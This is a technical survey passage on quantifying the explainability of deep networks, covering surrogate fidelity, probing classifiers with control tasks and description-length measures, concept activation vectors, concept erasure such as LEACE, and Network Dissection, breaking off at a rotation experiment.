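# Measuring how explainable a deep network is, from its hidden layers and with adversarial surrogate models

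## What is being measured

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted using examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Explainability, which many authors call interpretability, is the degree to which people can understand why a network produces its outputs. Researchers have proposed many ways to quantify it. Some use the network's internal computations, and others use additional models that researchers train for the purpose. These methods do not all measure the same thing, and comparing them requires some vocabulary.

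### A small network and its explanations

Take a classifier that sorts greyscale photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into three classes: fish, bird and dog. Its input is a list of 4,096 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A first layer of 100 units receives this list. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

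The result $a_j$ is the unit's activation for that photograph, and the 100 results together are the layer's activation. A second layer of 50 units does the same with those 100 numbers. An output stage then turns the 50 numbers into three scores that add up to one, say 0.91 for fish. The two layers between input and output are the hidden layers. (In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a "unit" may also be a whole channel, which is one small filter that the network applies at every position of the picture.) Training starts from random weights and shifts them slightly after each batch of labelled photographs to raise the score of the correct class.

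This toy network has about 415,000 weights and constants. Anyone with the file can print all of them, along with every activation for any photograph, and still not know why the network scored this picture 0.91 for fish. But networks often have some internal order. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that Zeiler and Fergus inspected an image network in 2014 and found early layers that detected edges and deeper ones that responded to more complex patterns.

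An explanation can take several forms. A heat map colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the score for fish. A sentence may describe what a unit responds to. Or the explanation may itself be a model: a researcher records the network's answers on many photographs and trains a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to give the same answers. A second model of this kind is a surrogate. Its fidelity is the closeness of its outputs to those of the network, in the simplest case the share of inputs on which surrogate $g$ and network $f$ agree:

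$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,]$$

The true class of the photograph does not appear in the formula. A surrogate that copies the network's mistakes gets full marks for them.

Faithfulness is a stricter requirement because the explanation has to reflect what actually produces the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Suppose the toy classifier does the same, and a decision tree that relies on the outline of the fish agrees with it on 930 of 1,000 test photographs because fish and fingers nearly always appear together. The tree has a fidelity of 0.93, but it isn't a faithful explanation because the classifier's output depends on the fingers.

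Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires an extra premise. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call it the "model assumption", which says that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found that much of the existing work on faithfulness relies on this assumption, but they did not endorse it. Barez and colleagues' survey contradicts it, stating that two models with identical input-output behaviour may use radically different computations. Without this assumption, fidelity is mostly a one-way test. A surrogate that disagrees with the network on many inputs cannot be a faithful account of it, but one that agrees may still be unfaithful.

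### One explanation, a method, or the network

An explainability score can describe a single explanation, the method that generates explanations, or the network. Published measures often don't separate the three.

An explanation of one prediction can be good even if most of the network's behaviour remains obscure. In the fish example, the heat map for one photograph marks little besides the fisherman's fingers. Blanking out the fingers lowers the score for fish from 0.91 to 0.20, while blanking out an equally large area elsewhere changes almost nothing. The explanation is good because it is short and faithful. But for photographs without hands, the classifier might add up faint contributions from hundreds of scattered pixels, so that no small region accounts for the answer. The explanation of the first photograph would still be good, but it would not cover these other predictions.

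Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, which concerns the patterns present in general. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) writes a global explanation as $X(f)$, since it depends on the whole model $f$, and a local one as $X(z_i)$, since it depends on a single input-output pair $z_i$. The paper also proposes a criterion that requires comparing explanations: different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same model and distinct explanations for distinct models.

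Researchers usually score an explanation method by running it on many inputs and averaging the results. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor, 2019) lists some properties that belong to the method alone, including portability (how many kinds of model the method can handle) and translucency (how far it relies on looking inside the model). A method's average faithfulness, however, also depends on the network. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

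To score the network, a researcher can hold the method fixed and vary the network. A low score may come from an obscure network or a weak method, and the score alone doesn't show which. If researchers try several methods and the score itself is sound, the best result gives only a lower bound on how explainable the network is, which a better method may raise. A high score doesn't establish that the network is transparent, either. *XALIGN* (2026) repeats Lipton's warning that researchers often conflate transparency, meaning how a model computes its output, with what can be said about the model after training, and that optimising one does not guarantee the other. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and refuse to treat explainability as a property of the model alone, because an explanation is useful only to the people who have to understand it and act on it.

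### With users, with stand-ins, or with nobody

Where people come into the measurement is the subject of a classification by Doshi-Velez and Kim that most later authors still use.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanations, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task.

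A human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can do it. They may choose the better of two explanations. They may also receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the network's output, whether or not that output is correct, which is called forward simulation. How well people manage this on new inputs is the simulatability of the network under that explanation. Since some outputs are easy to guess without help, Barez and colleagues subtract what people achieve unaided:

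$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

A harder variant, counterfactual simulation, asks what would have to change in the input for the network to give a different answer.

A functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human participants with a formal proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such a proxy most appropriate once someone has validated it, for example in experiments with humans. Reporting a sparser model as more interpretable assumes that this validation has been done.

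Most automatic scores, including fidelity and the test of blanking out pixels, belong to this last level. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures are rough, since the researchers agreed with the model on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the same imbalance.

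### Faithful and convincing

An explanation can persuade people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to humans. Their simplest example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce the sort of reason a person would give, but its training doesn't tie that reason to what the classifier computed.

They also construct a more troubling case, in which highlighting words in a text to explain a model's answer helps users but has no connection to how the model reached its decision. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more sensible, so they trust those answers more and get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

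The invented system is a problem for the classification above, because it would do well in an application-grounded test, the level closest to real use. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor user performance should count as evidence of faithfulness. That seems right, but such tests still have some value. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need a faithful explanation. A judge who takes an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending for the model's actual reasoning does need one, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for that judge.

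Real methods have shown the same gap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reported that some widely used heat maps did not depend on the parameters of the network they were meant to explain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes one of the methods that failed, Guided Backpropagation, as essentially an edge detector. It traces the outline of the bird in the photograph, which looks like a good reason for the answer "bird". The heat map over the fisherman's fingers has the opposite problem, because it is faithful but many viewers would take it for a fault in the method.

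### Why nobody agrees on a definition

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim saw little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still lists the lack of a definitive, operational definition among the field's main challenges, and *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls the definitions, requirements and metrics "overloaded". Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11% of the papers they counted gave any formal definition of what they were trying to achieve.

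Explainability is hard to measure partly because different audiences need different explanations. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found this to be true of data scientists and managers. It also found that some scholars confine the term to the input features behind an output, while others include everything that makes a system more understandable. Another difficulty is that there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

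Islam and colleagues tried to produce a number anyway, and their 2019 proposal is instructive because it is so simple. They started from the old psychological finding that people can handle about seven pieces of information at a time, and counted "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. With $N_i$ chunks going into the model, $N_o$ chunks in the explanation, and an interaction strength $I$ between 0 and 1 for how far the chunks' effects depend on one another, they defined explainability as

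$$E = \frac{w_1}{N_i} + \frac{w_2}{N_o} + w_3\,(1 - I)$$

where the weights add up to one and are equal by default. They applied this to models that predict mortgage bankruptcy, using the original input features, a selection based on knowledge of the domain, and a small set of new features built around the "five Cs" by which lenders traditionally judge credit risk.

| Features | $N_i$ | $N_o$ | $I$ | $E$ |
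|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 | 0.556 | 0.1701 |
| Domain-related | 7 | 7 | 0.5233 | 0.2539 |
| Newly constructed | 7 | 5 | 0.5251 | 0.2723 |

The score rises by about 60% from the first row to the last, and about nine tenths of that rise comes from the two counts. $E$ does not measure faithfulness, so five chunks with no bearing on the prediction would get the same value if their interaction strength were the same. The gain also came from giving the models different inputs, so the three rows do not compare explanations of one fixed model. Islam and colleagues classed their formula as a proxy measure and left studies with people to later work.

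More recent proposals tend not to use a single number. Barez and colleagues want separate results for faithfulness, completeness (how much of the behaviour the explanation covers), stability across repeated runs, causal validity, and usefulness to humans. They regard their formulas as a starting point.

### Two ways to get a number

Methods that read hidden layers treat activations as evidence about what the network computes. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, sort these methods by the part they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks, or a layer's representations as a whole. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two directions of work. A researcher can start with a component and ask what it does, or start with a concept, a property that people can name such as "striped", and search the network for something that corresponds to it. This search often uses a probe, a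 small classifier that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. Both approaches produce a description of something inside the network. The score measures how well the description matches the activations, or how much the output changes when the researcher alters the part described.

The other kind of measurement uses auxiliary models, such as a surrogate. If a tree with ten branches reaches high fidelity, the network's behaviour on those inputs is simple in at least that sense, but not if it takes an enormous tree. Other auxiliary models are adversarial, trained to cause an explanation, or the model that uses it, to fail. In 2019 Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose work Jacovi and Goldberg describe, trained models to imitate the original's predictions while offering different explanations for them. Some methods are games in which a prover selects evidence to convince a verifier, and a second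 prover may try to mislead it. A basic surrogate needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can build one for a commercial system whose activations they cannot obtain.

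## What a hidden layer encodes: probes and concept directions

The simplest quantitative test of a hidden layer is to train a probe on its activations and measure the probe's accuracy. Researchers have done this since the mid-2010s, and much of the later work is about how to interpret that accuracy.

### Probing a frozen network

The researcher first freezes the network, so that its weights stay as they are. She runs labelled inputs through it and stores the activations $h_k$ that layer $k$ produces for each one. On most of these she fits a linear classifier,

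$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where the softmax function turns a list of totals into probabilities that add up to one, and only the weights $W$ and constants $b$ change during training. She tests the probe on the inputs she held back. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. A probe on the first layer of the toy fish classifier would have 303 numbers to adjust: three weights for each of the 100 units, and three constants. Its labels could be the three classes or any other property, such as whether a hand is visible.

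Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the network's own classes as labels. Their main example was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into the ImageNet classes. The probe misclassified 94% of held-out photographs after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth, and the error fell at almost every step between. This surprised them, because training directly rewards only the last layer for separating the classes. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel to a single number per picture. This discards where things were in the picture, which may explain some of the early layers' poor results.

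In Alain and Bengio's view, the curve is consistent with information theory because deeper layers put information into a more convenient form without adding any. Each layer computes its activations only from those of the previous layer, so it can't hold more information about the class than the pixels do. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to run.

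They compared probes to thermometers that one can hold against any layer. However, high accuracy at some layer doesn't establish that the network has learned the property, because random layers can make classes easier to separate. In their own small network for reading handwritten digits, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### High accuracy, low selectivity

A second difficulty is that the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose activations for each word depend on the sentence it appears in. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units correctly tagged 97.3% of words in held-out sentences.

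Hewitt and Liang then built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so that "walk" might count as an adjective throughout. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe of the same design, trained on the random tags, reached 92.8%. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

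$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}} = 97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$$

A linear probe on the same activations was right on 97.2% of the real tags but only 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes are practically equal in accuracy. But the larger one has enough capacity to memorise most of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that the layer represents grammar and not just the identity of words. (Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe memorised anything, only that it could have.)

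Cutting the hidden layer of the larger probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. A linear probe is not always the right choice. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the most accurate probe still had hidden layers after Hewitt and Liang tuned the designs for selectivity.

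The correction can also reverse a ranking of layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut.

The control works only if each word keeps the same random tag every time it appears. If every occurrence of "walk" got its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and a large probe would look as selective as a small one. Barez and colleagues describe the control more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs.

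*Probing via Prompting* raised a more serious objection in 2022. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, about 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that, because the tags are random, the layer can't encode the control task and only the probe can have learned it. The objection seems sound, because the layer encodes word identity, which determines the random tags. Selectivity is best used to compare probes on one layer, and more cautiously to compare layers.

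Control tasks remain in use, and newer versions are designed to test for the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) keeps the original design, which assigns each word one random tag. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning to predict whether transplanting a state will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random state whose transplant succeeds above a random one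 whose transplant fails. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, though other shortcuts might still contribute.

### Bits instead of accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to search for a probe size that gave a useful contrast. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. Imagine two people who both have the activations, while only the first has the labels and must send them to the second in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length of this "online code" is

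$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ stands for activations, $y$ for labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If the property is easy to read from the layer, a few examples are enough for a good probe and the code is short. If the probe has to memorise thousands of words, it predicts badly for a long time and the code grows.

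They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 in the table refers to ELMo's activations for each word before the model uses the rest of the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
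| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. At layer 1 the accuracies differ by less than six points, while the code lengths differ by a factor of more than five.

Voita and Titov also tried a second code, in which the sender transmits the probe explicitly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}\Big]$$

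The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights, given as a distribution $\beta$, to someone who starts from an agreed distribution $\alpha$. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the labels once the probe is known. Training with this objective prunes units that don't reduce the total description length. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two codes gave similar lengths throughout.

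Code length also distinguishes trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a version of ELMo with random weights above layer 0, a probe reached 95.7% on part of speech, against 97.8% for the trained model, but the online code was about 50% longer for the random version (294 kilobits against 192). Code length was also more stable, since changing the probe's random seed swapped the first and second layers in the ranking by accuracy but not in the ranking by code length. However, code length grows with the number of examples and labels, so a value in kilobits is meaningful only alongside a comparison case. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

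The theory behind the lion photograph came from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use, such as all linear probes. The observer's remaining uncertainty about a property $Y$, given activations $X$, is the average loss of the best predictor in the set, and the usable information is the amount by which the activations reduce it:

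$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no activations. Suppose half of all photographs contain a hand. Without activations, the best forecast has an average log loss of one bit per photograph. If the best linear probe reduces the loss to 0.2 bits, the layer holds 0.8 bits of linearly usable information about whether a hand is present.

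Computation can increase usable information, although it cannot increase information in the classical sense. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message completely determines the plain text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing. Alain and Bengio's falling error curve is the same effect. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this idea to hidden layers, which can hold a lot of total information about a property but little usable information if they encode it in a highly nonlinear form.

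We therefore can't say how much a layer encodes until we specify the probe. Small families of predictors have a practical advantage. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information from a limited sample stay close to the true value when the family isn't too rich. But usable information measures only how well the best predictor performs, not how hard it is to find. With a probe of 1,000 hidden units, there would be plenty of usable information about Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so controls are still needed.

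None of these corrections detects a probe that relies on a real but irrelevant pattern. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used learners' texts to look for a representation of language proficiency in several language models. The probes tended to pick up the language and topic of a text instead. On texts from outside the training collections, the model whose probes performed best varied irregularly from layer to layer, so the results did not show which model represented proficiency best. Testing on a different collection exposed the probes' reliance on language and topic. A control with random labels would not have exposed it, because topic is present in the activations.

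### From a probe to a direction

For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe amounts to a direction in activation space. The further an input's activations lie along it, the more strongly the probe predicts that the concept is present. There are several ways to find this direction. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) subtracts the average activation for ungrammatical sentences, $\mu^0$, from the average for grammatical ones, $\mu^1$, to get the direction $\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0$. It repeats the fit on 100 random subsets of the data, normally with 1,600 sentences each, to see how much the results depend on the sample.

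*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses directions to measure how sensitive a network's output is to a concept, a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network up to layer $l$, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

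The analyst then takes a photograph $x$ of a zebra and calculates how the zebra score would respond to a tiny shift of the activations along that vector. Writing $f_l(x)$ for the activations and $h_{l,k}$ for the remaining part of the network, from layer $l$ to the score of class $k$, this is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

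The TCAV score is the share of the photographs $X_k$ of that class for which the derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\,[\,S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\,]$$

If the derivative is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.9. The score ignores the size of the derivative, so 90 tiny positive effects and 90 large ones give the same result.

Kim and colleagues checked the TCAV score in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see how much it had relied on them. For cabs and cucumbers, the scores for the "image" and "caption" concepts closely tracked this reliance. They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye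 disease. For the mild grade, the score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more serious grade, which is consistent with the model often grading mild cases as moderate.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random photographs as counterexamples. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this eliminated the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. Passing the test shows that an effect exists, but not that it is large. If the 500 scores averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the concept would pass easily, although a single run would fall below 0.5 more than 40% of the time.

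In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of random examples matters. They trained vectors for the concept "tail" in the image network VGG16 with 50 random seeds, ranked test photographs by each vector, and measured what share of the photographs of two kinds of cat each ranking retrieved. This recall ranged from 18% to 86% for "tail", and from 1% to 41% for "fins" and two kinds of shark. To reduce the variation, they altered the examples slightly so that the concept and random sets lay further apart, and averaged ten classifiers. Recall for "tail" then ranged from 62% to 90%.

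These figures describe the vector, and TCAV scores may vary less. Soni and colleagues also describe their counterexamples as random arrays of numbers, whereas Kim and colleagues used photographs. A classifier can separate photographs from noise without representing tails at all. The remedy shifts each example towards the class that the network already predicts, so the improved vector may represent "cat" better but "tail" no better, and a test that counts retrieved cats can't show which improved. Still, every TCAV score depends on such a vector, so a score from a single random set deserves little trust.

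### Encoded and used

A successful probe shows that a classifier can find a property in a layer, but the rest of the network may not use that property. TCAV comes closer to measuring whether the network uses a concept. However, it tests only a tiny change to the layer's activations in one direction, and the network may respond differently when the concept is missing altogether. Removing the concept and measuring what changes is a more direct test.

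Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method that was then standard. Their networks predicted from a tweet whether its author had used a positive or a negative emoji. The tweets were also labelled by the author's race, inferred from dialect and location, and the researchers balanced the data so that race and sentiment were unrelated. A classifier trained on the hidden layer still recovered race in 64.5% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

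In adversarial removal, a second classifier learns to predict the concept $z$ from the layer while the network trains to make it fail. With $h$ for the part of the network that produces the layer, $c$ for the part that predicts the task label $y$, and $L$ for the prediction loss, the two sides minimise

$$\min_{adv}\; L(adv(h(x)), z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)), y) - L(adv(h(x)), z)$$

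In practice, a "gradient reversal" step between the layer and the adversary does this. It passes activations forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the network is trained to increase the adversary's error.

The adversarial training appeared to work, since the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, its accuracy was 59.7%. Using five adversaries at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. They also checked whether the network had removed race only from the tweets it was trained on, but race was still recoverable from those.

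A likely reason is that the adversary trains on a layer that keeps changing, so the network only has to defeat the adversary's current version, while the later classifier trains on a fixed layer. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets nearly all of ten such classifiers got right contained rarer words, whose representations training may not have updated often enough to remove the information. They concluded that researchers should not rely on the adversary's own score and need a separately trained classifier to verify the removal.

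### Erasure by formula

Later methods restricted the adversarial setup to get firmer guarantees. RLACE, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it, trains a linear predictor against a linear edit of limited rank. *LEACE* (2023) then showed that the linear case needs no adversarial training. It defines "linear guardedness" as the condition that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess under any convex loss. Its central theorem is that this condition holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, that means the difference of averages $\theta$ is zero.

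One half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss. Replacing each activation with the mean of its class cannot increase a linear predictor's average loss. If all the class means are equal, the predictor then receives the same input every time, so its output cannot depend on the class.

The method, which shares the paper's name (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

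$$r(x) = x - \mathbf{W}^{+}\,\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{W}\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $x$ is an activation and $\mathbf{W}$ rescales the layer's activations so that they vary equally in all directions. $\mathbf{P}$ picks out the part that covaries with the concept, $\mathbf{W}^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept.

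The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose a unit's activation is always 0 when a concept is absent. When the concept is present, the activation is 3 in a quarter of cases and −1 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE doesn't change the unit. Yet the rule "present if the activation is negative" is right 87.5% of the time if the concept is present in half of all cases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, as in the toy network, the averages become 0.75 and 0, and an ordinary linear probe can find the concept again. A single erasure therefore isn't enough to keep a concept from the rest of a deep network. *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which repeats the erasure at every layer in turn.

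Amnesic probing combines erasure with a test of behaviour. The researcher runs the network with and without the erasure and compares its loss on its ordinary task:

$$\Delta = L(\text{network after erasure}) - L(\text{network})$$

An erasure test needs a control that deletes the same number of random directions, since any damage to a layer can hurt performance. If erasing part-of-speech information from one layer of a language model changes its predictions no more than the control does, the predictions did not depend on the linear form of that information in that layer, even if a probe could identify part of speech there with 97% accuracy.

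A large $\Delta$ is harder to interpret. Fish and hands nearly always appear together in the fish classifier's photographs, so the average activation with a hand differs from the average without one partly because of the fish. Erasing "hand" by removing that difference would lower the score for fish even in a classifier that looked only at the animal's outline. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, limits such damage by preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a constraint that applies within each class of the task, which here would mean comparing fish photographs with and without hands. The choice of eraser also matters, since *LEACE* reports that its minimal edit preserves performance substantially better than other edits with the same guarantee. Part of any measured drop may therefore come from the erasing method and not from the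 network's use of the concept.

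## Scoring single units and features

A probe uses a whole layer, so its accuracy can be the same whether one unit carries a concept or two hundred units share it. To label individual units, researchers need to measure how closely each unit's activation follows a given concept.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed such a measure for image networks. It requires images labelled with what they show and where. They merged five existing collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, which covers scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels.

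A unit in these networks is a channel, so it produces a small map of activations for each picture. The method finds the threshold that unit $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It then enlarges each map to the size of the picture and keeps the region $M_k(x)$ above the threshold. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection of the two regions divided by their union:

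$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over every picture that has at least one label of the same category as $c$.

Suppose a convolutional version of the fish classifier has a unit that might detect hands, and only two photographs have labels for parts of the body. In the first, the unit's region covers 100 pixels and the hand covers 150, with 80 pixels in common. In the second, the unit's region covers 20 pixels and the hand covers 50, with no overlap. The intersections total 80 pixels, and the unions total 170 + 70 = 240. The score is therefore 80/240, or about 0.33.

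Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and label it with the concept that gave that score. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts among its detectors. The cut-off is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share just under 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the counts but not the ranking of networks. The fixed 0.5% also limits the scores for concepts that cover large areas. If the unit's region takes up 0.5% of the relevant pictures and a concept takes up 10%, the overlap score cannot exceed 0.05, even if the unit fires only on that concept.

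To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 pictures per unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already agreed with a human-written label, 194 of 256 in the last layer and 57 of 96 in the first. Bau and colleagues blame the poor first-layer result on Broden, whose colours and textures don't describe most of what these early units respond to. More generally, a unit that detects something missing from Broden gets a low score, however clear its role would be to a person.

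The count of unique detectors separates networks that perform about equally well. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, AlexNet's accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. A version with three times as many units in the last convolutional layer, and a simpler output stage, had many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy. Part of a layer's score may therefore reflect its width. (Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.)

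### The rotation experiment

The 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer produce 256 numbers at each position in a picture. Bau and colleagues replaced these numbers with 256 mixtures of them by applying a random rotation $Q$. For example, if one unit responds to dogs and another to lamps, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives one new unit that responds to both and another whose output rises for lamps and falls for dogs.

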